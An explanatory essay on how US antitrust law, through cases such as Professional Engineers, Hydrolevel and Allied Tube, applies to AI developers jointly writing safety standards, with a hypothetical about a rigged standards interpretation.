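# Common AI safety standards and the antitrust law of standard setting

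## Antitrust law, safety standards and the bodies that write them for AI

A safety standard is a written set of requirements or recommended practices for a product, test or process, meant to keep the product from doing harm. In the United States, private bodies write most such standards, and their committee members often work for competing companies. Antitrust law, which prohibits agreements and conduct that suppress competition, applies because a committee of rivals that decides how a boiler must be built also decides which boilers will be hard to sell. AI developers now write standards for testing, securing and releasing their models, and six companies have promised the White House minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Whether antitrust law protects, tolerates or forbids such standards depends on general rules that courts worked out long before AI, and on a smaller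 set of cases about standards.

### Agreements that restrain trade

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the oldest of the main US antitrust statutes. Its Section 1 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". In *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018), a case about the terms on which shops accept credit cards, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated the settled reading that Section 1 outlaws only unreasonable restraints. Courts have never read the section literally, which would make it cover almost any business contract, since a promise to buy from one seller is a promise not to buy from another. A plaintiff must therefore show that there was an agreement and that it unreasonably restrained trade.

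Separate companies make an agreement when they commit to a common course of action. If a developer decides alone to hold back a model until it passes certain tests, Section 1 does not apply, even if competitors later copy the decision. Companies that choose the tests together and each commit to waiting for the results have made an agreement, however good their motives. The restraint is whatever the agreement stops someone from doing, such as selling a product, setting a price or choosing a release date. Section 2 of the Act does not require an agreement. It forbids a firm from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals instead of outcompeting them.

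Most of the argument in cases about standards is over whether an agreement was reasonable. But courts condemn a few kinds of agreement without examining their effects, because these almost always restrict competition and cut output. Price fixing is the usual example. The others include agreements among competitors to limit production or divide up customers, and some group boycotts, in which firms agree to refuse to deal with another firm or to deal with it only on set terms. Under this per se rule, a defendant may not argue that the fixed price was fair or the quota sensible.

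The per se rule typically applies only to "horizontal" agreements, those between competitors. A standard that rival AI developers write together is horizontal, so whether it avoids the per se rule depends on its content. A shared method for measuring whether a model can help someone break into a computer network does not resemble a cartel, but a promise among the leading developers to release no more than one new model a year does, because it explicitly limits output. A plaintiff would certainly ask a court to condemn that promise per se.

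### The rule of reason, step by step

Courts judge all other restraints under the rule of reason, which looks at a restraint's actual effect on competition. Suppose five developers agree to sell coding models to businesses only after an approved laboratory has tested them for a fixed list of security failures, and a smaller company sues. *American Express* sets out what each side must prove.

- The smaller company goes first. It must prove that the agreement has a substantial anticompetitive effect, one that harms consumers in the relevant market. It can do this directly, with evidence of higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Or it can do it indirectly, by proving that the five have market power (the ability to raise prices or exclude rivals without losing so much business that it does not pay) and adding some evidence that the agreement harms competition.
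- If it succeeds, the five developers must show a procompetitive rationale. They might prove that buyers could not previously tell a secure model from an insecure one, and that they now compare models on security and buy more of them.
- If the five manage that, the burden returns to the smaller company, which must show that they could reasonably have achieved the same benefit by less restrictive means. They might have accepted results from any competent laboratory, for instance, or published the results and let customers decide.

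The first step is a serious obstacle. In *American Express*, the federal government and several states proved that the card company had raised its fees to merchants, and still lost. The U.S. Supreme Court majority held that a card network sells one product, the transaction, to shoppers and merchants at once, so higher merchant fees alone did not prove that the overall price of a transaction had risen. It also noted that the number of card transactions had grown by 30 percent between 2008 and 2013. People who challenge a standard written by competitors start from a somewhat better position, because the Court said in the same opinion that it had not needed to define the market precisely in earlier cases where competitors had agreed not to compete in some way.

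The test in *American Express* has three steps. Some appeals courts add a fourth, in which the judge weighs the proven harm against the proven benefit. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which favours vigorous enforcement, has urged the federal agencies to state that there are four steps. The fourth step could decide a case about a standard that has a real but modest benefit and does heavy harm to outsiders. If nobody can identify a less harmful alternative, such a standard passes the first three steps but may fail the fourth.

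Antitrust law does not require organizations that set a joint rule to choose the least restrictive one possible. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this in *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021), a challenge to rules by which American colleges jointly limited what they gave their athletes. The association complained that the trial judge had in effect required it to use the least restrictive rule possible. The justices agreed that such a requirement would be wrong but found that the judge had not imposed it. The judge had struck down only limits on education-related benefits, and only after finding the association's restraints "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary". Under this reasoning, a standards committee need not find the least strict safety test that would work, but it runs a risk if it adopts one far stricter than its purpose requires.

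### Treble damages, and who can claim them

Private parties, as well as the government, can enforce the Sherman Act. They have a strong incentive to do so, because a plaintiff who wins normally receives three times the proven loss, known as treble damages, plus legal fees. Courts also hold every member of an unlawful agreement liable for the whole loss, so a minor participant can owe far more than it gained. In 2004, Congress relaxed the damages rule for some standards bodies.

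An antitrust plaintiff must show more than a loss, though. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), Brunswick, a large maker of bowling equipment, had taken over bowling centres that would otherwise have closed. Pueblo, which ran competing centres, argued that the takeovers were unlawful and claimed three times the income it would have earned had those centres shut. An appeals court accepted this theory, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected it. The Court held that a plaintiff's loss must be the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent. Pueblo was in effect complaining that it had too many competitors. In *Atlantic Richfield v. USA Petroleum* (1990), the Court held that the same requirement applies in price-fixing cases. A loss caused by an illegal agreement counts only if it comes from whatever makes the agreement harmful to competition.

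This requirement, called antitrust injury, would limit who could sue over an AI safety standard. A developer whose customers leave over a published test showing that its model is insecure would probably recover nothing, because it lost them to better information. If the leading developers agreed to slow their releases, a developer outside the agreement would gain impatient customers, so the natural plaintiffs would be the customers who waited longer or paid more. The Department of Justice can seek an injunction without having suffered any loss.

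### Why standards from rivals are useful and suspect

Many buyers cannot judge for themselves whether a product is safe. A hospital choosing an AI system has no practical way to find out how often the system leaks patient records, and it cannot compare six suppliers if each reports results from its own test. A common test solves this problem and saves suppliers the cost of satisfying a different examiner for every customer. Most of the people able to write a good test work for the companies that build the product, which gives them a conflict of interest. Excluding them from the committee that writes the test would remove that conflict, but it would also remove most of the expertise.

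Engineers who write a requirement still have a conflict of interest, because they know how their own employer's product will fare under it. They can choose a limit that costs their employer nothing but is very expensive for a competitor to meet. Economists call this way of harming competition "raising rivals' costs". Engineers can also use the meetings for other business, and the American Antitrust Institute warns of collaborations that mask per se violations.

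The college athletics association in *Alston* is an example of a body that combined safety standards with limits on pay. In 1905, 18 people died playing American football, and President Theodore Roosevelt called Harvard, Princeton and Yale together to review the rules. The association that grew out of that meeting was, in the words of the U.S. Supreme Court, "[o]rganized primarily as a standard-setting body". From the start it also declared that no student who took money for playing could represent a college. More than a century later, its members were defending limits on what athletes could receive, under rules that the lower courts had found to depress compensation. The association received no special treatment for having begun in response to a safety crisis.

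### The engineers who thought competition was dangerous

In the leading case on safety as a defence, the government sued the National Society of Professional Engineers over a canon of ethics that prohibited members from submitting competitive bids. Clients had to choose an engineer on reputation and skill before they could discuss the fee. The society answered that bidding would tempt engineers to quote low and then skimp on the design work, leaving the public with unsafe structures.

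In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the prediction was true. It reasoned that Congress, by passing the Sherman Act, had already judged that competition produces better goods and services as well as cheaper ones. That judgement covers safety, and a defendant cannot ask a court to reverse it for one trade. The society also invoked freedom of speech and association, unsuccessfully, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978)*. The justices returned to the case in *Alston* and said that an industry that believes its special characteristics justify an exemption should take the argument to Congress.

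The ruling is narrower than it may sound. Quinn, an engineer, reassured colleagues in *The United States Supreme Court Decision* (1980) that nobody now had to bid; the society just could not forbid members to bid if they wished. The Court also accepted that a profession's ethical rules may regulate competition in ways that promote it, and that such rules should be judged under the rule of reason. How developers argue for a safety agreement therefore matters a good deal. If they argue that competing on speed leads to skipped tests, and that they have therefore agreed not to compete on speed, they are repeating the engineers' argument, which the Court rejected. But a court will consider the argument that customers could not see which models were secure and that a common test now lets companies compete on security, because that describes a benefit to competition.

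AI safety standards are harder to justify under antitrust law because much of the harm from AI falls on third parties. Boiler buyers want boilers that will not explode, so a sound safety standard makes the product more attractive to them. But the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack is usually not a customer of the company whose model the attacker used, and many customers would prefer a more capable model without the safeguard. The safeguard's benefit is real, but it arises outside the market in which the developers compete. In *American Express*, the Supreme Court credited a restraint for curbing harm that one party's conduct did to others, but those others were in the same market. The American Antitrust Institute wants the agencies to count only efficiencies "in the relevant market", which would exclude benefits to people outside it.

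Antitrust specialists disagree about how far safety can justify agreements between competitors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports a panel's views on whether AI firms that agree to slow the rollout of new capabilities for safety's sake need special protection. One respondent thought that *Professional Engineers* (1978) arguably barred any attempt to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, and that such weighing was beyond the agencies' expertise. Another was content to leave legitimate cooperation to the rule of reason, but recalled a long history of anticompetitive standards set "under color of safety justifications". The first respondent's reading of *Professional Engineers* is the better one for an agreement that only slows rollout. The disagreement matters less for a standard on testing or disclosure, since its drafters can usually point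 to some benefit to buyers.

### Who writes standards for AI

Five bodies, very different in make-up, do much of this work.

- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the AI committee that two global standards organisations, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, run jointly. National standards bodies are its members, and its best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on how an organisation should manage its AI systems.
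- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, tests advanced models and works with developers on voluntary standards.
- CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the joint AI committee of two European standards organisations. It drafts the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act.
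- The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to develop safety practices for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.
- MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, began with benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software, and released a safety benchmark for chatbots, AILuminate, in 2024.

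These differences matter legally. NIST is a federal agency, so its own acts are not agreements among competitors, but companies that agree with one another to enforce a NIST document have made their own agreement. The Frontier Model Forum is at the other extreme because its members are direct rivals and include several of the strongest developers.

### Federal guidance, withdrawn and not yet replaced

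For nearly 25 years, companies planning to work with competitors could consult the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in April 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies defined markets and assessed harms and efficiencies. They also described "safety zones" within which the agencies would not ordinarily challenge a collaboration (Wiley Rein, *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, 2026). They would have been of limited use to a group of frontier AI developers, because the general safety zone covered only collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20 percent of the market, and the guidelines expressly excluded the anticompetitive effects of standard setting from their analysis.

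The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, saying they no longer gave reliable guidance. They issued no replacement, apparently because they had run out of time, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*. They encouraged businesses to read the statutes and case law instead. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC under President Trump, has attributed the withdrawal to "spite and resentment".

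On 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into possible new guidance, with comments due by 24 April. The example topics in the FTC's announcement were joint licensing, conditional dealing with competitors, algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labour collaborations. Safety standards were not among them, though lawyers at Wiley Rein suggested that businesses could comment on standard setting. The American Antitrust Institute asked for guidelines without safety zones. In July the agencies were still revising the guidance, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

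By then the debate had begun to move from guidance towards legislation. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) presented a proposed bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate joint work on AI security risks. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for an exemption that would let rivals coordinate a slower pace of development. Ferguson, speaking personally and naming no company, responded that firms asking for both regulation and an exemption were asking for barriers to entry, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Other lawyers doubt that frontier developers need a waiver for most of what they want to do. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow collective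 safety work.

Most of the experts on the Chamber's November panel also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. Several mentioned the business review letter, in which the Department of Justice says whether it intends to challenge a company's planned arrangement. The letter covers only the Department's current intentions, and a private plaintiff could still sue for treble damages.

On 3 December 2026, the Department issued a nine-page memo on how companies should control their own use of AI and on the prosecution of its misuse (Smalley, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, 2026), which are separate subjects from standard setting. The agencies appear to have published no successor to the 2000 guidelines, so developers must still work out from decided cases what a standards committee may do.

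## The Hydrolevel case: a standards body's liability for its volunteers

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held a non-profit engineering society liable for a letter that two of its volunteers had arranged for the benefit of one manufacturer. The letter only interpreted one paragraph of the society's boiler code and left the text unchanged, but it helped drive a small competitor out of business.

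### The dinner and the letter

The society, usually called ASME, had more than 90,000 members and published over 400 codes and standards. It issued its boiler code as advisory, but 46 states had adopted it. A boiler that runs short of water can explode, so one paragraph of the code required a low-water fuel cutoff, a device that automatically cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. The gauge glass is on the outside of the boiler and shows the water level.

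McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Its version used a floating bulb that sank with the water and tripped a switch. Hydrolevel, which entered the market in the mid-1960s, sold a fixed electrical probe that cut off the fuel once water no longer covered it. But boiling water surges and bubbles, so the probe sometimes cut off the fuel when the boiler had plenty of water. Hydrolevel added a time delay to prevent this. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Hydrolevel Corp. v. American Soc. of Mechanical Engineers, Inc.* (1981), fuel kept flowing for 60 to 90 seconds after the water dropped below the probe. This met the code as long as the installer put the probe high enough for the delay to end while water was still visible in the gauge.

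In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an important customer of McDonnell & Miller, decided to switch to Hydrolevel. John James, McDonnell & Miller's vice-president for research, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee in charge of that part of the code. The chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at a boiler insurance company. According to *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, a Texas A&M University teaching case for engineering students, James and his firm's head of sales, Eugene Mitchell, took Hardin to dinner at the Drake Hotel in Chicago. They discussed Mitchell's idea of asking ASME what the paragraph meant.

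James and Hardin worked on the question together, and Mitchell signed it. They asked ASME whether the code required the cutoff to operate immediately when the water reached the lowest visible point, or allowed a delay that let it operate after the water had dropped out of sight. Anyone who cared about boiler safety would choose the first. The question omitted the fact that mounting the probe higher made Hydrolevel's device safe.

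The letter went to the secretary of ASME's boiler committee, a full-time employee, who followed the rules and passed it to Hardin, the chairman of the relevant subcommittee. The rules allowed a chairman to answer alone by treating the reply as an "unofficial communication", and Hardin did so. On 29 April 1971 the secretary signed Hardin's answer and sent it out on ASME letterhead without checking it. Hardin wrote that the cutoff must operate "immediately and positively" at the lowest visible point, and that a time delay would leave "no positive assurance" against a dangerous fall in the water level. The appeals court noted that the second statement does not follow from the first, because whether a delay is dangerous depends on where the device sits.

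### Hydrolevel's decline, and who paid

McDonnell & Miller instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's cutoff failed the ASME code. Hydrolevel found out months later from a former customer, and in March 1972 demanded that ASME send a correction to anyone who might have received the letter. By then James chaired the subcommittee. He stayed out of its discussion, according to Texas A&M University, but he reported its recommendation to the main committee and suggested a warning paragraph for the reply. In a muddled reply, the committee "confirmed the intent" of the first letter, conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, and closed with James's warning that any delay must end before the water fell out of sight. Hydrolevel's lawyer later told the justices that ASME had sent this reply only to Hydrolevel.

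After the *Wall Street Journal* described Hydrolevel's troubles in 1974, ASME investigated. It did not discover that James had helped write the original question, and it commended him for his "forthright" conduct. His role became public in March 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within months. Before the trial, it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

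The insurance company settled for $75,000. ITT, the conglomerate that had bought McDonnell & Miller, settled for $725,000. ASME went to trial, in part because its officials thought a settlement would encourage nuisance suits. In 1979 the jury put Hydrolevel's loss at $3.3 million. The judge subtracted the $800,000 already paid and trebled the rest, for a judgment of $7.5 million. The appeals court upheld ASME's liability but found the damages excessive and ordered a new trial on them. The second jury found a loss of $1.1 million, or $3.3 million after trebling. Claims for lawyers' fees came to more than $4 million, and the case settled for $4.75 million. ASME had made no money from the letter but paid nearly six times as much as the companies whose executives had arranged it.

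### Apparent authority

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal. An agent has apparent authority when the principal has led outsiders to believe that the agent may speak for it. A company that gives someone a title and its letterhead generally cannot disown what that person tells customers, even if it privately forbade the statement. Courts had long used this doctrine to make principals pay for an agent's fraud. In 1929, for example, the Supreme Court held a railway liable for an employee who had forged a shipping document only to enrich himself.

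The trial judge in *Hydrolevel* had used a rule more favourable to ASME, which had proposed it. He told the jury it could hold the society liable only if the society had ratified the volunteers' actions (approved them afterwards) or if the volunteers had acted in the society's interests. The jury still found against ASME. The appeals court upheld liability on the broader ground of apparent authority, and five Supreme Court justices agreed. Chief Justice Burger supported only the result, because he thought ASME had ratified the scheme by never disavowing it and the Court had no need to go further.

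The majority reasoned that the letter worked only because customers trusted ASME. If McDonnell & Miller had sent the same words on its own letterhead, customers would have read them as sales talk. By letting Hardin answer in its name, ASME gave him the power to damage a business, and only ASME could supervise how its volunteers used that power. The majority also rejected each of the limits ASME sought on its liability.

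- If liability required ratification, a society could protect itself by staying ignorant of what its volunteers did. The rule would therefore reward poor supervision.
- A requirement that the volunteers intended to benefit the society would have nothing to do with competition. Hydrolevel lost the same customers whatever Hardin's motive was.
- ASME's non-profit status did not help it either. It earned fees from its codes and gained prestige and influence from them, and it was best placed to prevent the next abuse.
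- ASME also argued that treble damages are a punishment, which courts do not impose on a principal for an agent's private wrongdoing. The majority answered that treble damages compensate victims and deter violations as well.

The majority also cited evidence that James's employer had valued him for this kind of work. In 1973 an executive at McDonnell & Miller recommended keeping him on and credited the firm's success partly to his skill at influencing code-making bodies "to 'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a planned strategy and cited the firm's market share of more than 70 percent.

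### The dissent

Justice Powell, joined by Justices White and Rehnquist, thought the Court had created strict liability for voluntary associations. ASME did not compete with Hydrolevel, and two volunteers had deceived ASME for someone else's benefit. Powell considered ASME as much a victim of the conspiracy as Hydrolevel was. He pointed out that a judgment of more than $7 million would destroy many non-profit organizations, and feared for professional, charitable and even religious bodies. He also doubted that any procedure could stop a determined fraud. Refusing to answer questions about its codes might protect a society, but it would help nobody else.

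The majority replied that ASME evidently disagreed about procedures, since it had already introduced new ones because of the lawsuit. It also predicted that plaintiffs would usually prefer to sue a rich company over a non-profit that might win a jury's sympathy. Powell answered that this case showed otherwise. Powell had the stronger argument, and liability of this kind was one reason Congress relaxed the damages rule in 2004.

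Other parts of the dissent are weaker. Powell claimed that under the new rule ASME would be liable if a building employee stole ASME's stationery and gave it to McDonnell & Miller. But apparent authority depends on what the principal has led outsiders to believe. ASME had put Hardin in charge of the subcommittee that interpreted the code, while it had never presented its building staff as experts on boilers.

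The facts support both sides on whether procedures can work. Hardin's scheme was simple, and it would probably have failed if the rules had required someone without a stake in the outcome to write the answer. But extra reviewers are of little use if they do not know about the conflict of interest. The full subcommittee considered the matter in 1972 and another committee investigated it in 1974, but neither uncovered the scheme because nobody had told them who wrote the question.

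### Why an interpretation can do as much harm as a standard

To change the boiler code openly, McDonnell & Miller would have had to persuade a committee to ban time delays, and Hydrolevel might have heard about it and objected. To get an interpretation, the company needed one cooperative chairman, and the reply came 17 days after the question. Neither the question nor the reply mentioned Hydrolevel, so a customer could easily take the reply for a routine technical ruling, yet it carried the authority of a code that most states had made law. The majority was struck that a single "unofficial" response could do so much damage.

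At oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), Hydrolevel's lawyer, Carl Schwarz, proposed that ASME give notice and take comments before interpreting a code that had the force of law. A justice objected that the society had a lot of mail to answer. Schwarz replied that most inquiries came by telephone and needed no hearing, but that there would have been no case if Hydrolevel had been able to comment on the letter at issue before it went out.

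The ruling does not make every mistaken interpretation unlawful. The majority noted that the case did not involve "a good faith interpretation" that health or safety considerations reasonably supported. The justices decided only whether ASME was liable for a Sherman Act violation. They did not decide whether the letter had harmed competition, because ASME no longer disputed that someone had violated the Act.

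### An AI version

Suppose a non-profit body publishes a standard requiring developers of AI coding models to stop them from giving users working instructions for breaking into a computer network. The leading laboratory, which makes 70 percent of sales to banks, screens each request before its model answers. A smaller rival lets its model start answering while a second system monitors the answer and cuts it off within a few lines if it is dangerous. In tests, those few lines never contain anything an attacker could use. A large bank moves its business to the rival.

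An employee of the leading laboratory chairs the panel that interprets the standard. She and a panel member from an auditing firm draft a question for a colleague to send in. She then writes the official answer, which is that a safeguard "fails" if it acts after the model has begun to respond. The standards body posts the answer under its own name, and the laboratory's sales staff forward it to every bank they know.

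If the rival can prove an antitrust violation, the employee is personally liable, and so is the laboratory, whose staff planned the scheme and used the result. The auditing firm also risks liability, as the boiler insurer did. The standards body is liable even if its directors never saw the answer, because it let the chair speak for it. *Hydrolevel* gives no reason to hold other panel members liable if they knew nothing about the plan.

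Proving the violation could be difficult. A company cannot make the agreement that Section 1 requires with its own employee. Hardin and James worked for different companies, and the auditor plays Hardin's part in this example. If the chair had acted alone, the rival would have to argue that the standards body was the other party to the agreement, although only the chair had acted for it. Powell mocked this argument by asking whether James had "conspired with himself". The rival might do better under Section 2, which requires no agreement, given the laboratory's large market share. The rival would also have to show harm to competition and not just to itself, which would be hard if banks had five other good suppliers. If tests had shown that the first few lines sometimes did help attackers, and the chair had disclosed her employer's interest, the standards body could argue that the interpretation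 was made in good faith, a situation on which the Court did not rule.

ASME's reforms are a reasonable starting point for an AI standards body. According to Texas A&M University, at least five people must now review an interpretation before its release, up from two. ASME also publishes its replies to non-standard questions. Reviews of published interpretations had already caught a few technical errors by the time of the Supreme Court's decision. ASME states on its letterhead that an interpretation may change and that readers can appeal. Staff and committee volunteers sign a pledge to follow conflict-of-interest guidelines.

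Those rules would not necessarily have exposed the scheme in the example, because five reviewers could approve the answer without knowing who wrote the question. An AI standards body should add some more specific ones:

- Anyone who submits a question must name their employer, everyone who helped to draft it, and any product they know the answer would affect.
- Nobody who helped with the question, or whose employer sells a competing product, may write the answer or vote on it.
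- The body must show a draft to any company whose product would fail under it, and allow time for a response.
- If the body corrects an answer, it must publish the correction as prominently as the original and send it to everyone who received the original directly.

The second rule is the hardest to apply to frontier AI. Hardin could have passed the question to his subcommittee and asked James to stay out of it. But if most of a panel's members work for competing laboratories, the rule might leave too few people to answer, even before the body considers the broader need for balance on its committees. The body could have academics, customers and government testers write the answers, and let the laboratories comment only in writing and on the record. Government testers may already have to follow their own agency's ethics rules, and ASME (2014) allows government employees to follow those instead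 of ASME's rules if the two are similar.

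## The Allied Tube case: packed votes and standards that become law

Unlike the volunteers in *Hydrolevel*, who avoided a committee vote, the steel companies in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) won one. They paid for more than 200 new members to join a standards body and vote against a competing product, which broke none of the body's rules. Because state and local governments routinely turned the standard into law, the companies argued that influencing it was a form of lobbying, which antitrust law does not prohibit. This was an unusually good defence, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected it by seven votes to two.

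### The electrical code and the 1980 meeting

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, then had more than 31,500 members, including manufacturers, insurers, academics, firefighters and government representatives. It publishes the National Electrical Code, which sets requirements for wiring in buildings, and revises it every three years. Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia had adopted the Code word for word, and 19 more had adopted it with only minor changes. Even where no law required compliance, testing laboratories normally refused to list products that did not meet the Code, many contractors and distributors would not use those products, and many insurers would not cover buildings that departed from the Code.

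The Code allowed builders to run wires through steel conduit, a hollow tubing, and almost all conduit on sale was steel. In 1980 Indian Head began to offer conduit made of PVC, a plastic, which it claimed was more flexible than steel, cheaper to install and less likely to short-circuit. But there was a scientific basis for concern that PVC might burn in a high-rise fire and give off toxic fumes.

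Indian Head proposed adding plastic conduit to the 1981 edition. One of the association's professional panels approved the proposal, which then went to the annual meeting for a decision by simple majority of the members present. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, met with other steel companies and its independent sales agents to plan a response. They agreed to fill the meeting with new members whose only function was to vote against the proposal. Together they recruited 230 people and paid over $100,000 for their memberships, registration and attendance. Allied alone recruited 155, including employees of two divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director.

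At the meeting, group leaders told the recruits where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct their votes. Few of the recruits had the technical papers they needed to follow the discussion, and none of them spoke. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the other members favoured plastic by 390 to 164.

The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal, reasoning that the steel companies had circumvented the rules without violating them. Indian Head sued in October 1981. Allied conceded that it had conspired to keep plastic out of the Code and had a financial interest in doing so. The association later accepted plastic conduit, for low buildings in the Code's 1984 edition and for all buildings in 1987.

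Applying the rule of reason, the jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. But it also found that Allied had subverted the consensus process, had harmed competition, and could have opposed plastic by less restrictive means. It awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, which was trebled to $11.4 million.

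The award covered only the harm that exclusion from the Code caused "of its own force in the marketplace", such as sales lost to the stigma of exclusion in places where plastic conduit was still legal. It did not cover sales that Indian Head lost because governments adopted the 1981 Code. The trial judge still threw out the verdict, reasoning that the association was "akin to a legislature". An appeals court reversed that ruling, and the federal government filed a brief urging the U.S. Supreme Court to side with Indian Head.

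### The right to lobby for anticompetitive laws

The trial judge had relied on Noerr-Pennington immunity, the rule that antitrust law does not apply to genuine attempts to persuade government to act, even for anticompetitive ends. The rule is named after two cases. In the first, *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), 24 railroads had hired a public relations firm to turn lawmakers and the public against long-distance trucking. The firm produced material that appeared to come from independent citizens and civic groups. The truckers sued, saying the campaign had persuaded the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier loads.

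The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the railroads, reasoning that an agreement to ask for a law has little in common with a price-fixing agreement or a boycott, in which companies give up their own freedom to trade or take away someone else's. Government depends on people telling it what they want, and much of its information probably comes from people who hope to gain. A ruling against the railroads would also have raised doubts under the constitutional right to petition. It therefore did not matter that the railroads wanted to destroy the truckers or had deceived the public. Nor did it matter if the publicity had driven away some of the truckers' customers, since that harm was incidental to a real effort to change the law.

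In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court applied the immunity to efforts to influence executive officials and said it holds "regardless of intent or purpose". Several appeals courts now treat the immunity as an application of the First Amendment, as the article *Noerr-Pennington* (2014) documents.

The main exception is for shams. A company that files baseless objections to a rival's licence application, expecting to lose but hoping to cause expense and delay, has no immunity, because it is using the process itself, rather than the outcome, to harm the rival. A company that hopes to win keeps its immunity even if its methods are disreputable. *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991) shows how far that immunity extends. One local firm controlled more than 95 percent of the billboard market in Columbia, South Carolina. The mayor and other council members were friends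 of its majority owner, and the firm sometimes gave their campaigns money and free billboard space. When a competitor, Omni, started putting up billboards, the firm's executives asked the city for restrictions. The council limited the size, location and spacing of billboards, which did the firm little harm because its own billboards were already up.

A jury found that the firm and the city had conspired, and awarded Omni damages. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, six to three. It refused to make an exception for officials who conspire with a private party, because officials often and properly agree to do what some group of citizens asks, and courts have no workable way to pick out the corrupt agreements. Other laws cover bribery. A lawyer who had filed a brief against the city complained that a "back-room deal" could now determine who gets the business, according to the Los Angeles Times'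 *Supreme Court Shields Local Officials From Antitrust Suits*. The justices left open Omni's claims about the firm's private conduct, such as spreading false rumours and persuading customers to break their contracts, since none of that was a request to government.

### Why the steel companies had no immunity

The Court in *Allied Tube* accepted much of the company's argument. It agreed that Allied genuinely wanted to influence state and local law, and that the campaign was not a sham, since many governments did adopt the 1981 Code. It also agreed that the harm the Code did by itself was mostly incidental to that effort. The Court could not limit antitrust immunity to direct lobbying, because the railroads in *Noerr* had received immunity for a campaign addressed to the general public.

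None of this was enough. The Court said that immunity depends on the source, context and nature of the restraint.

- The source is whoever imposed the restraint. If a valid government decision imposed it, the people who asked for it are absolutely immune. But the jury had awarded damages for exclusion from the Code itself, and a private association was responsible for that. The association was not a "quasi-legislative" body just because legislatures usually copied it. No government had given it any authority, and many of its members had money at stake and did not answer to the public.
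- The context was private standard setting, which courts had policed under antitrust law for decades. In politics, everyone expects partisanship. Competitors may set standards together only on the understanding that they will do so in a nonpartisan way that benefits competition. Rounding up supporters is therefore acceptable in an election but may be unlawful in a standards meeting.
- As for the nature of the conduct, Allied had gone beyond trying to persuade an independent decision-maker. It had organised the votes that made the decision. The association's members included makers, distributors and users of conduit, so a vote to exclude plastic was in part an implicit agreement not to trade in it.

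The Court called all this "commercial activity with a political impact" and admitted that the case was close. It worried that a test based only on political purpose would protect competitors who fixed a price as long as they also recommended it to a regulator, or who jointly cut output to draw attention to their industry's troubles and prompt legislation. On that reasoning, if the leading AI developers all stopped releasing models to press Congress for regulation, their political aim would not by itself make the stoppage immune.

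The opinion also describes the private safety standards that antitrust law tolerates. These can significantly benefit competition when they rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and when the procedures prevent members with an interest in limiting competition from biasing the result. Most lower courts had judged standards under the rule of reason because of these potential benefits. Allied's compliance with the association's rules did not by itself make its conduct lawful, because such rules may contain no real safeguards. Allied's lawyer conceded that the company would have had no immunity if the rules had given steel manufacturers a veto.

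Allied could lawfully have fought plastic conduit by presenting accurate scientific evidence to the association and arguing for it vigorously, and by joining other steel companies to lobby every state legislature. Instead, it packed the vote. An AI standards body that gives a vote to anyone who pays a fee is exposed to the same tactic, because a large laboratory could enrol hundreds of employees for less than it spends on employing one person.

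### What the Court left open, and the dissent

The ruling is narrow. The Court did not decide whether Allied's conduct violated the Sherman Act, although it had agreed to consider the question, and it declined to set out rules of liability for standard setting. It limited its holding to economically interested parties that exercise decision-making authority in an association of market participants. The holding does not cover people who only argue before such an association, but the Court did not say they would be immune. It also did not decide whether it mattered that Allied had used the Code's rejection of plastic as a selling point.

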